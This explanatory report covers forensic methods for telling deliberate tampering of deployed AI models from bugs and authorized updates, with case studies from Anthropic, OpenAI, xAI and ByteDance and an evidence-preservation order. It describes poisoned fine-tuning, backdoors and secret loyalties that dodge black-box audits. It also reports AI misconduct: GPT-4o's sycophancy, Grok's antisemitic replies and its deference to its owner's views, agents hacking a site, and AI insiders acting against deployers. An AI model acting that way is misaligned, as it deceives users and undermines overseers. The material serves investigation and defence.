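# Telling malicious tampering from bugs and authorized updates after an AI model's behavior changes

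## What can change in a deployed model, and what an investigator must decide

Before an AI company releases a model, it tests and signs off one exact combination of weights, prompts, settings and code, called the approved version. The deployed version is whatever combination is answering users at a given moment, and it can differ from the approved version within hours. A measured difference in behavior between the two is a divergence, and someone has to explain it. Most of the possible explanations are ordinary, such as an update that worked as planned, an update that had an unforeseen effect, or a script that loaded the wrong file. But someone with authorized access may also have altered the model on purpose and hidden the change, which can look the same from the outside.

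Telling malicious tampering from bugs and authorized updates is a task for AI forensics, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* as the investigation of an AI system after an incident, to a standard that could survive a challenge in court or before a regulator. The field is young. Established digital forensics manuals cover disks, memory and the documented handling of evidence, but give little detail on weights, training data or prompts. An AI system may also answer differently when an investigator repeats a question. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their procedure as a scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

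### What produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a large language model, which has billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after a given stretch of text. When a customer types a question into a bank's chatbot, a safety filter, usually a smaller model that recognizes forbidden topics, checks the message. A router picks the machine, and sometimes the model, that will handle it. Serving code then assembles the full text for the model to work on: the system prompt (standing instructions that users normally don't see), the conversation so far, any documents retrieved from the bank's files (the retrieval sources), and descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as web search or a payment function. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, a sampling step picks one,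 and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The arrangement varies from company to company, but a change to any of these parts can change what users read.

The weights change only through training, or when someone edits or replaces the file that holds them, and training is slow and expensive. A base model first learns to predict text from an enormous text collection. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI, in a 2025 post on how it updates ChatGPT, describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses from people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then strengthens behavior that scores highly on a set of reward signals. Research teams repeat this work often. In about a year, OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model, each with new post-training and often with many minor adjustments that staff had tested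 separately before combining them. OpenAI evaluates the combined model before launch, but an odd behavior in it doesn't show which change caused it or who contributed that change.

A model's name doesn't reliably identify what is running. In its release notes, OpenAI (2026) announced on 10 February an update that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone without changing its name, both in ChatGPT and in the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model). Anthropic, by contrast, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. But some older short names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, point to the latest dated snapshot of that version, so a customer who uses one could receive new weights without changing anything.

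The system prompt is plain text, and a product team can rewrite it in an afternoon. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically revises the prompt of its consumer apps, and those revisions don't apply to the API, where customers write their own. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a history of the published prompts, found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that Anthropic had changed the prompt for Opus 4 twice, and the one for Haiku 4.5 once, without a new version number. The prompt for Fable 5.1 had gained a long passage against reproducing song lyrics and an instruction to avoid the word "genuinely". A user whose request for lyrics was refused could easily think the model had been retrained. The published text is also incomplete. Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and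 when Willison questioned Fable 5.1, it described further instructions that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's notice about the published prompt.

Sampling can turn on a single number. The weights give each candidate token *i* a score *z_i*, and the usual rule turns scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

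*T* is the temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the sampler picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% of the time at T = 0.5. Editing this setting therefore changes the model's behavior without changing its weights. The provider sets the default, and customers can often override it, though according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Haiku 5.5 can reject the attempt with an error. The entry for 3 November lists three older models whose text carries a watermark, a statistical pattern in the wording that software can detect. For one of the three, the watermark may be missing if the customer has changed the sampling settings, which suggests that it is added during sampling.

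Routing and filtering can send a request to a different model. In Anthropic's apps, a risky cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5 may go to the older Opus 4.8, and some questions on toxicology or virology go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The filters check files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, so material the user never wrote can trigger a switch. The app displays a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. On the API, the customer has to set up the fallback. Otherwise the software receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and a label for the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic keeps retuning these filters and also considers trust signals about the user's account, so two people who ask the same question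 on the same day may well get answers from different models.

Engineers who run the servers change the serving code, often for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior, such as speed or cost. Anthropic lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic as infrastructure that can change while the model ID stays the same, and tells customers who notice an unexpected difference that an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause". Such updates probably are the most frequent cause, but anyone with something to hide would also blame one.

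Customers often control a model's retrieval sources and tools. A document store changes whenever someone adds, removes or re-indexes a document, so a clerk can change a chatbot's answers by uploading a new price list. Either the customer or the provider can change a tool. On 7 October 2026 Anthropic restricted the web-fetching tool in its Managed Agents service, which runs models that act through tools on a customer's behalf. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in the session, and an address that appears only in the agent's system prompt doesn't count. An agent instructed in its system prompt to open a particular page could have begun to fail that day, even though neither its weights nor its prompt had changed.

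The same release notes have entries on 19 of the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November 2026. Most concern platform features and would not change what a model writes. But Anthropic also launched new models on four dates between 22 September and 9 November, and release notes cover only the changes a company announces.

### What changed, who approved it, and what its author wanted

An investigator has to establish what changed, whether the change was authorized, and what its author intended, and evidence on one of these rarely settles another. For example, comparing two system prompts can reveal a new line, but the line looks the same whether the whole product team approved it or one employee added it without approval. The investigator can check for approval in the ticket, which is the record of a requested change with its purpose, scope, author and approvers. The investigator also needs evidence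 about the author to determine intent.

A change is authorized when the people entitled to approve it have approved its actual content. Approving a ticket for "formatting fixes" doesn't authorize a rule about competitors' products included in the same edit. Tampering is a deliberate change meant to alter the model's behavior in a way its author conceals from those entitled to know. Under these definitions, a divergence has five possible explanations, illustrated here with invented examples.

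| Explanation | Deliberate? | Actual content approved? | What the author wanted | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized change, expected effect | Yes | Yes | The stated purpose | A new prompt rule shortens answers, as the ticket predicted |
| Authorized change, unforeseen effect | Yes | Yes | The stated purpose | Training for a warmer tone also makes the model agree with false claims |
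| Accidental change | No | No | Nothing of the kind | A deployment script loads last month's settings |
| Unauthorized shortcut | Yes | No | To help, with no wish to hide the effect | An engineer loosens an overactive filter at night and skips review |
| Tampering | Yes | Sometimes | An effect that others entitled to know would not learn of | Training examples quietly teach the model to favor one supplier |

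Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to keep open a null hypothesis they call benign but harmful behavior, in which the system worked as built and did harm without being attacked. It is harder to distinguish a shortcut from tampering. The engineer in the table has broken procedure if she tells the team in the morning, but she has tampered with the model if she arranges the edit so that nobody will find out how it now behaves, however good her reasons. Concealment afterward doesn't prove that the change was secret from the start, because people also cover up honest mistakes out of embarrassment.

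Both engineers are insiders. An insider is a person or AI agent with legitimate access to the systems that build or serve the model, and the word doesn't imply wrongdoing. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note that official US definitions cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", including harm by someone who believes the act is righteous. Their memo extends the idea to AI models that have authorized access inside government agencies and can act against their deployers' wishes. Much of the misconduct they list comes from controlled tests, and they acknowledge that models may not behave that way in deployment. Still, the list of who might have made a change should include any agent that can edit code or training data.

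Tampering can pass through normal approval, so a valid approval doesn't rule it out, and a missing approval doesn't prove it. The ticket may misdescribe the change, and reviewers who read only the ticket then approve it without seeing the actual content. Reviewers can also be deceived when they read everything. They might approve a few hundred training examples that each look harmless, without knowing that together the examples will make the model favor one company's products. That change is still tampering, even though its actual content was authorized, because its author concealed the effect. The approver may also be responsible for the tampering. For example, a senior executive with the authority to approve a change can hide its purpose from the board, the auditors and the users.

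### Secret loyalty

The most serious form of tampering gives the model a secret loyalty, so that it serves someone's interests without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls the beneficiary the principal, who might be a hostile state or an executive of the company that made the model. A published instruction to favor the maker's products would be an overt loyalty, which customers, competitors and the press can at least argue about.

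Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, place secret loyalty at the top of a scale of tampering, above sabotage, political bias and backdoors. Performance tests fairly easily reveal sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and blanket political bias. A backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a particular phrase appears, is harder to find because a tester has to try that phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger and schemes for its principal across many situations, but they judge that current models lack the awareness and agency for this. Narrower loyalties are already feasible. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models of three sizes with such loyalties and had auditors probe them from the outside. Detection improved when the auditors knew who the principal was, but remained low. Monitoring the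 training data, by contrast, reliably identified the poisoned samples.

A model can also favor its maker because of what its training data happened to contain, which is not tampering. Detecting this bias does not show what caused it.

### What each investigator can reach

Most outsiders never see the training data that revealed those loyalties. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by this kind of access. White-box access, which the company's own staff have, covers the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced them. A business that runs someone else's model usually has grey-box access, which covers the deployment's logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool calls, but not the model's internals. A regulator who arrives after the fact typically has black-box access, which is limited to inputs, outputs and timing. Real cases don't always fit these categories,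 and an investigator may have the weights but not the training data.

In their invented example, a financial advisory firm's assistant, which runs on another company's model, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction.

- The model's provider traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples and reports that cause with high confidence.
- The firm finds that the suspect entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behavior by itself, and that its policy checks ran as configured. It can report how the deployment behaved with medium confidence, and the model itself stays closed to it.
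- The regulator can show that the harmful behavior is systematic. It can't tell whether the cause lies in the model or in what went into the model, and the provider has since updated the model anyway, so its confidence is low.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these grades to a story they invented, so the grades illustrate their argument but don't test it. The experiment by Lamerton and Roger is better evidence for the same ordering, at least for secret loyalties. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that white-box techniques are often approximate and give indications, not automatic proof of cause, which limits even a high-confidence finding. The provider in their story has established what changed, but not who added the poisoned examples, with whose approval, or for what purpose. A customer or regulator has almost no way to investigate those questions unless the provider hands over its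 records.

The provider has the deepest access to the model, but also the most to lose from what an investigation finds. A culprit who works there may have that access too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators with only black-box access to save time-stamped transcripts and ask the provider for disclosure early, before another update replaces the model that did the harm.

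## What investigations of real behavior changes found

AI companies have published explanations for a handful of real behavior changes, usually after users had complained for days or weeks. In the best-documented cases, nobody seems to have intended harm. These cases show that a company can take a long time to find an unintentional fault, even when it has the weights, code and logs.

### Three server faults at Anthropic

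In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. The company couldn't at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. By late August the reports had persisted and increased, so the company investigated and found three separate faults in the systems that serve the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each fault in unusual detail.

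On 5 August the router began sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can work on at once). The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across machines, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The router tended to keep a conversation on the server that had already answered it, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

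The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code sometimes had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic identified the problem and reversed the change on 2 September.

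The third fault traces back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround. The cause turned out to be mismatched numerical precision. The models computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to a more precise 32-bit format to save time. Two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could then give different results, which removed that token from consideration.

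In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), engineers deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding problem, and they removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been masking a different fault. The servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

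The compiler fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it only in Haiku 3.5, and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September because user complaints fitted the same fault, and rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the problem there.

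Anthropic worked from user reports, its history of deployments and code changes, and a small test program that triggered the compiler fault. Several things slowed the investigation. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Staff had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected the load-balancing change made that day.

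Outsiders could see the Thai characters but not the router. The compiler fault was the only part that people outside Anthropic could examine, because Anthropic gave its test program to the engineers who had developed the approximate method. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic acted in bad faith. Still, an insider who knew what the workaround was masking could have removed it on purpose, with the same code change and the same good justification.

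### Two choices and a bug in Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code began again in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes, two of which the company had made deliberately.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly reduced waiting. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, but users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it restored high effort as the default.

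The other deliberate change was a line in the system prompt. Anthropic's new Opus 4.7 model tended to write at length, so on 16 April the company added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When staff later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

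Engineers introduced the bug between those two, on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so it can see why it made earlier edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's pause, engineers wrote code that was meant to delete the older reasoning once. But the code deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude continued with less and less record of what it had been trying to do. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Some also complained that they reached their usage limits faster, which Anthropic believes was a side effect of the same bug.

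This code had passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the cause harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, and Opus 4.6 didn't.

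Since reviewers had approved the code containing the bug, it counts here as an authorized change with an unforeseen effect. But if several people and programs can miss an accidental fault, they could also miss a deliberate one, and its author could point to the same approvals.

Anthropic could confirm immediately that the API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, which confined the search to the software around the model. An outsider could have attempted only a rough version of this comparison, by giving the same task to Claude Code and to the model through the API, and differences in prompts and settings would have made the result less clear.

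In both Anthropic investigations, three causes affected different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like one general decline. An investigator who stopped at the first cause that explained some of the complaints would have missed the other two.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI saw within days that its April 2025 update of GPT-4o had gone wrong, but it never established exactly why. The rollout in ChatGPT began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. By Sunday the problem was clear to staff, who changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

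OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term user feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales". One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

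OpenAI called this an early assessment, and that caution is appropriate. Neither post describes retraining the model with one of the changes left out, which would be expensive. Without such a test, the thumbs-up signal is only a likely contributor.

The records from before the launch are more useful for judging intent. OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. No evaluation before release measured sycophancy, but some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their concerns against the good results, launched anyway, and later called the decision wrong. Overruling a concern after discussing it openly looks more like bad judgment than a hidden plan, though the public has only OpenAI's description of that discussion.

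Users could see the flattery and share examples. But they had little help explaining it, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, hadn't proactively announced it, and had said too little about it in the release notes. By the time OpenAI published its longer explanation on 2 May, ChatGPT was back on the previous version, so users could no longer test the model it described.

### Prompt edits at xAI

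Elon Musk's company xAI has twice blamed unapproved edits to the system prompt for the behavior of its chatbot Grok. In February 2025, several users found the first edit, a line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because xAI let anyone read the prompt.

Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that, according to xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, an employee had made the change believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed" xAI's culture, and that Musk had played no part. The company removed the line after people pointed it out, and Babuschkin took the episode as proof that the system was working.

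Babuschkin had a point about the open prompt, because it let strangers publicly identify the exact words that had changed, which takes most investigators some effort. But nobody inside xAI had stopped the edit before it reached users, and the prompt didn't show who had approved it. If his account is right, the edit was an unauthorized shortcut. However, he didn't name the employee, so nobody outside the company could ask for that person's account, and the instruction protected the company's owner.

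The May 2025 edit was more conspicuous, and the explanation for it was less detailed. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about video games, baseball and the return of the HBO name. According to a Newsday (2025) report that included AP material, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?", and it replied with a passage about white genocide.

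Golbeck noticed that Grok kept making nearly identical points, whereas a chatbot's answers usually vary at random. She concluded that somebody had written the response into its instructions and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended. The investor Paul Graham thought it looked like a bug in a recent patch and hoped it wasn't something worse. Golbeck's test was a good one for an outsider, and it correctly pointed to an instruction, but it couldn't show who had written the instruction or why.

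Nearly two days after the edit, xAI published its account, which VentureBeat quotes in full. The company called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

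Nobody outside xAI can confirm the most important claim in that statement, that someone got around the review. If someone did, there should be a record of how, such as a login that bypassed the usual tool or a prompt that changed without a matching approval. xAI released no such record, and it didn't describe the method or name the person. In the statement as VentureBeat quotes it, xAI doesn't say outright that an employee made the edit, although its promise about employees implies it. Grok told a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but Grok can read news about itself, so its answer isn't independent evidence.

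The motive is also unknown. VentureBeat mentions a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment as possibilities. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa in public, which made some observers suspicious, but nothing published shows that he was involved in the edit. On the available evidence, the change could have been tampering or a clumsy shortcut by someone who thought management would approve.

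### Two disputed Grok cases from July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies on X, some of them praising Hitler. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts, and readers quickly found a recent line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The company removed the line the same day. Four days later, xAI instead blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a post. It said the code had supplied outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, even extremist ones.

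Outsiders had found a real edit that was made at the right time and could plausibly have caused the behavior, but xAI said a different change was responsible. Both may have contributed. Only xAI could see the code, and a published prompt is weak evidence if other software can add instructions that the public never sees. xAI presented the update as a mistake, but someone had written the old instructions, and the company didn't say who had brought them back into use.

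In the other case, there may have been no edit. Users of Grok 4, which xAI released the following day, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts on X before answering questions about contested subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. Willison repeated the test and saw the model run the searches. He found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt that Grok showed him, and suspected that the model had inferred that it should do so from Musk's ownership of xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation some days later and changed the prompt.

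A model with a secret loyalty might consult its owner's opinions, but Willison's explanation fits what he saw without assuming that anyone caused the behavior deliberately. Ruling out that someone trained the model to do it would require the training data, which xAI didn't release.

### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging its research in 2024. The case concerns models in training, not a deployed one, but the intern has been named and has given his account, and a court has issued a judgment.

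ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu in August 2024 and informed his university. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that the company confirmed the dismissal publicly only in October, after posts about him had spread on Chinese social media. ByteDance said that he had maliciously interfered with a research project's training tasks. It called rumors of 8,000 affected GPUs (chips used to train models) and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and said that the interference hadn't affected its commercial projects or large models.

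ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode reported that the company alleged he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources, and that he had repeatedly denied any involvement.

The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected the 8 million yuan claim for damages and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The ruling supports the claim that Tian broke his contract. But press reports of the judgment don't include the court's reasoning, so the rejection of damages doesn't establish that he did little harm.

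Tian gave his own account on a podcast released on 12 October 2026. He said he decided to fight back because a newer intern kept shutting down other people's programs and the team's leader did nothing about it. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had GPT write a program to stop or stall the other intern's jobs. He says he used it by hand about five times in about ten days, and he rejects the word "poisoning". He apologized to the company and accepts the 500,000 yuan. He also says he never denied what he had done, which conflicts with ByteDance's 2024 claim.

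Reports differ somewhat on his motive. On the podcast he denied competing for computing power. According to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Bloomberg, he said he shut down another intern's project to free computing resources for other researchers. Both could be true, since stopping a job frees the machines it was using.

A document by former colleagues, which began to circulate just after the podcast, describes much more extensive tampering. They say it began in March 2024 with LlamaGen, an image-generation project, and went on for about four months. According to the summary in 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), LlamaGen's training kept failing until a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of a standard text model the project relied on. The team later found that someone had altered the weights of the copy in its shared folder.

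Training runs for a video model called Goku then began to fail as well. The loss, a measure of the model's error during training, would jump, or a run would stop without explanation. The same code worked one day and failed the next. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the fault. They had to consider the hardware, data, settings and code, and a run's recovery after an adjustment didn't prove that the adjustment had fixed it. The colleagues say that Tian attended the meetings where they tried to find the cause.

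The team made its breakthrough by chance on 30 July, when someone noticed strange modifications on one machine to PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. According to the document, the login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found a large amount of code in Tian's personal folder that looked designed to disrupt training. 快科技 reports that, according to the document, some scripts used administrator rights to replace PyTorch files and then restored the original modification times and permissions so that the failures would look random.

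If that claim is true, Tian's description of a few stopped jobs is badly incomplete, since the only reason to restore a file's date is concealment. But it remains an accusation. Three people who worked on Goku signed the document, and 凤凰网科技 found that their public profiles partly supported its authenticity. Confirming who wrote the document doesn't confirm that its claims are true. ByteDance and Tian hadn't responded to the new claims when the site published its report.

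The colleagues also allege that Tian passed off an open-source image model as the one he was supposed to be training, and quietly added the word "City" to every user's request so that nobody could compare the two models directly. 快科技 warns that these claims come from one side and should not be treated as proven.

The parties disagree on how long the interference lasted. Tian says ten days, ByteDance alleged roughly two months, and the former colleagues describe about four months. The login records and the scripts could probably narrow this down, but the public has seen only descriptions of them.

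In another Beijing case, judges did test an insider's innocent excuse, although he had deleted data instead of changing a model's behavior. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes an engineer surnamed Wang who logged in to servers that his department had given up and entered a command to delete another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it and destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models in development.

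The record of the command showed that Wang had deleted the files, but he said he had thought nobody needed them. Prosecutors had to use his private messages to rebut this. In them, he agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and after the deletion he told the man he would dare to do it again. Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

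### What outsiders could check

The table compares the main cases. The third column shows the time from the change, or from the first known symptom, to a fix or a public explanation.

| Case | Symptom | Time taken | Cause given | Records used | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude servers, Aug–Sept 2025 | Worse answers, stray Thai or Chinese characters | 8 to 30 days to the first fix for each fault | Three infrastructure bugs | User reports, deployment and code history, a test program | The symptoms, and part of the compiler fault |
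| Claude Code, Mar–Apr 2026 | Less intelligent, forgetful, poorer code | 4 to 34 days, depending on the change | Two deliberate choices and one bug | User reports, code history, tests of prompt lines | The symptoms, and the announced change of default |
| GPT-4o, Apr 2025 | Flattery and excessive agreement | 4 days to the start of the rollback | Several training changes combined, tentatively | Evaluations, user trials, testers' remarks | The symptoms, until the rollback |
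| Grok, Feb 2025 | Ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump | Not stated | One unapproved prompt line | The readable prompt | The line, but not who approved it |
| Grok, May 2025 | "White genocide" in unrelated replies | Nearly 2 days | Unapproved prompt edit | Not disclosed | The symptoms |
| Grok posts, July 2025 | Antisemitic replies | 4 days | Code update that supplied old instructions | Not disclosed | The posts and the published prompt, but not the code |
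| Grok 4, July 2025 | Searched for Musk's opinions | Under a week | The model's own inference | Visible searches | The searches, but not the training |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Failed and erratic training runs | About 4 months, according to former colleagues | Deliberate interference, extent disputed | Login records, altered files, scripts | Press reports of the judgment |

For most of the causes in the table, the only evidence is the company's own account. Outsiders saw the symptoms in nearly every case, but they could read the change itself only in February 2025, and even then they couldn't check the story about the employee. Anthropic's account deserves more trust than xAI's statement of May 2025. Anthropic admitted errors that made it look careless, and gave dates, percentages and technical details that a former employee or business partner could have contradicted if they were false. xAI's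 statement offers hardly anything that someone else could check.

A company can let outsiders investigate more closely. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form their own view. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that OpenAI could redact their report but, except where they noted otherwise, redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. None of the public explanations in the table came with a comparable outside report.

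Nobody can use these cases to estimate how often tampering happens, either. A change becomes a published case only if someone notices it and finds the cause, and the company explains it or somebody leaks it. Honest faults have a fair chance of being published, because nobody is hiding them from the investigators and a candid explanation may win back customers. A competent insider who tampers with a model will try to keep anyone from noticing. The suspected insider tampering that did come to light was conspicuous. The Grok edits showed up in a readable prompt or in public replies, and the interference at ByteDance, according to the former colleagues, kept spoiling expensive training runs. A narrow secret loyalty like those Lamerton and Roger trained into their test models would probably not have attracted such attention.

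Companies may also prefer to deal with an insider quietly. ByteDance made no public statement for about two months, until rumors forced it to, and Insurance Journal (2024) called legal action against an intern for such a large sum unusual. Other firms may well have dismissed people for similar conduct without publicity. Published cases could also exaggerate the problem, because a company embarrassed by a change its managers wanted has a reason to blame a junior employee.

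Suppose the public learns of one in ten honest faults but only one in a hundred acts of tampering. The published cases would then make tampering look ten times rarer, relative to honest faults, than it is. If the two figures were reversed, tampering would look ten times more common than it is. Nobody knows the real figures, so even a much longer list of cases wouldn't show how common tampering is relative to honest faults.

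## Preserving the evidence and matching every difference to an approval

Anthropic found the causes of its 2025 server faults partly by searching its history of deployments and code changes. An investigator can only search records that still exist, and some of the best evidence about an AI system lasts less than a second. The investigation therefore starts by copying the evidence, before anyone knows whether a bug, an update or tampering caused the divergence.

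### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most perishable evidence first. An internet guideline called RFC 3227 advises them to copy a machine's memory before its disks, and its disks before any archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems, with nine levels from the most to the least perishable:

1. Memory on the AI chips, which holds the intermediate results of a computation. The next request may overwrite it, and investigators can rarely recover it unless engineers installed recording tools beforehand.
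2. The assembled context window, meaning the full text given to the model, with the system prompt and any retrieved documents. It usually vanishes with the request unless the serving software saves it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which only a recording already in progress can catch.
4. The working memory of the host machines. Investigators can copy it with standard methods, but they lack good tools for interpreting what AI software stores there.
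5. Serving logs, which list requests, responses and routing decisions. They are easy to copy if the company kept any.
6. The document store that the model searches, which can change at any time.
7. Saved records of what AI agents did, including their tool calls and stored memories.
8. Weights and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during or after training).
9. The training data and the records of how the company made the model. These last longest, but usually only the developer has them.

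The context window is especially valuable evidence because it contains every instruction the model received, whatever the source. Saved context windows from Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 would have shown whether the model had received the outdated instructions that xAI blamed.

The order ranks evidence by how quickly it is lost when nobody interferes with it. But an insider can delete a training file in seconds, even though training data is last in the order, and a company's own cleanup schedule may erase old checkpoints before old logs. If tampering is possible, one group of investigators should capture the short-lived evidence while another copies whatever a suspect could alter.

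Deleted evidence may survive somewhere else. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that an AI system leaves throughout its life, from design documents to user feedback, and advises investigators to search every stage, even if the offense seems to belong to only one. For example, a data supplier may still have the original files, and a storage server's access log can show who downloaded them. The operating system may keep traces of programs that ran and files that changed. An old test report can confirm how the model behaved on a particular date. The researchers drew the list from published literature and stopped adding to it when at least three further publications produced nothing new, so it's a useful checklist but probably incomplete.

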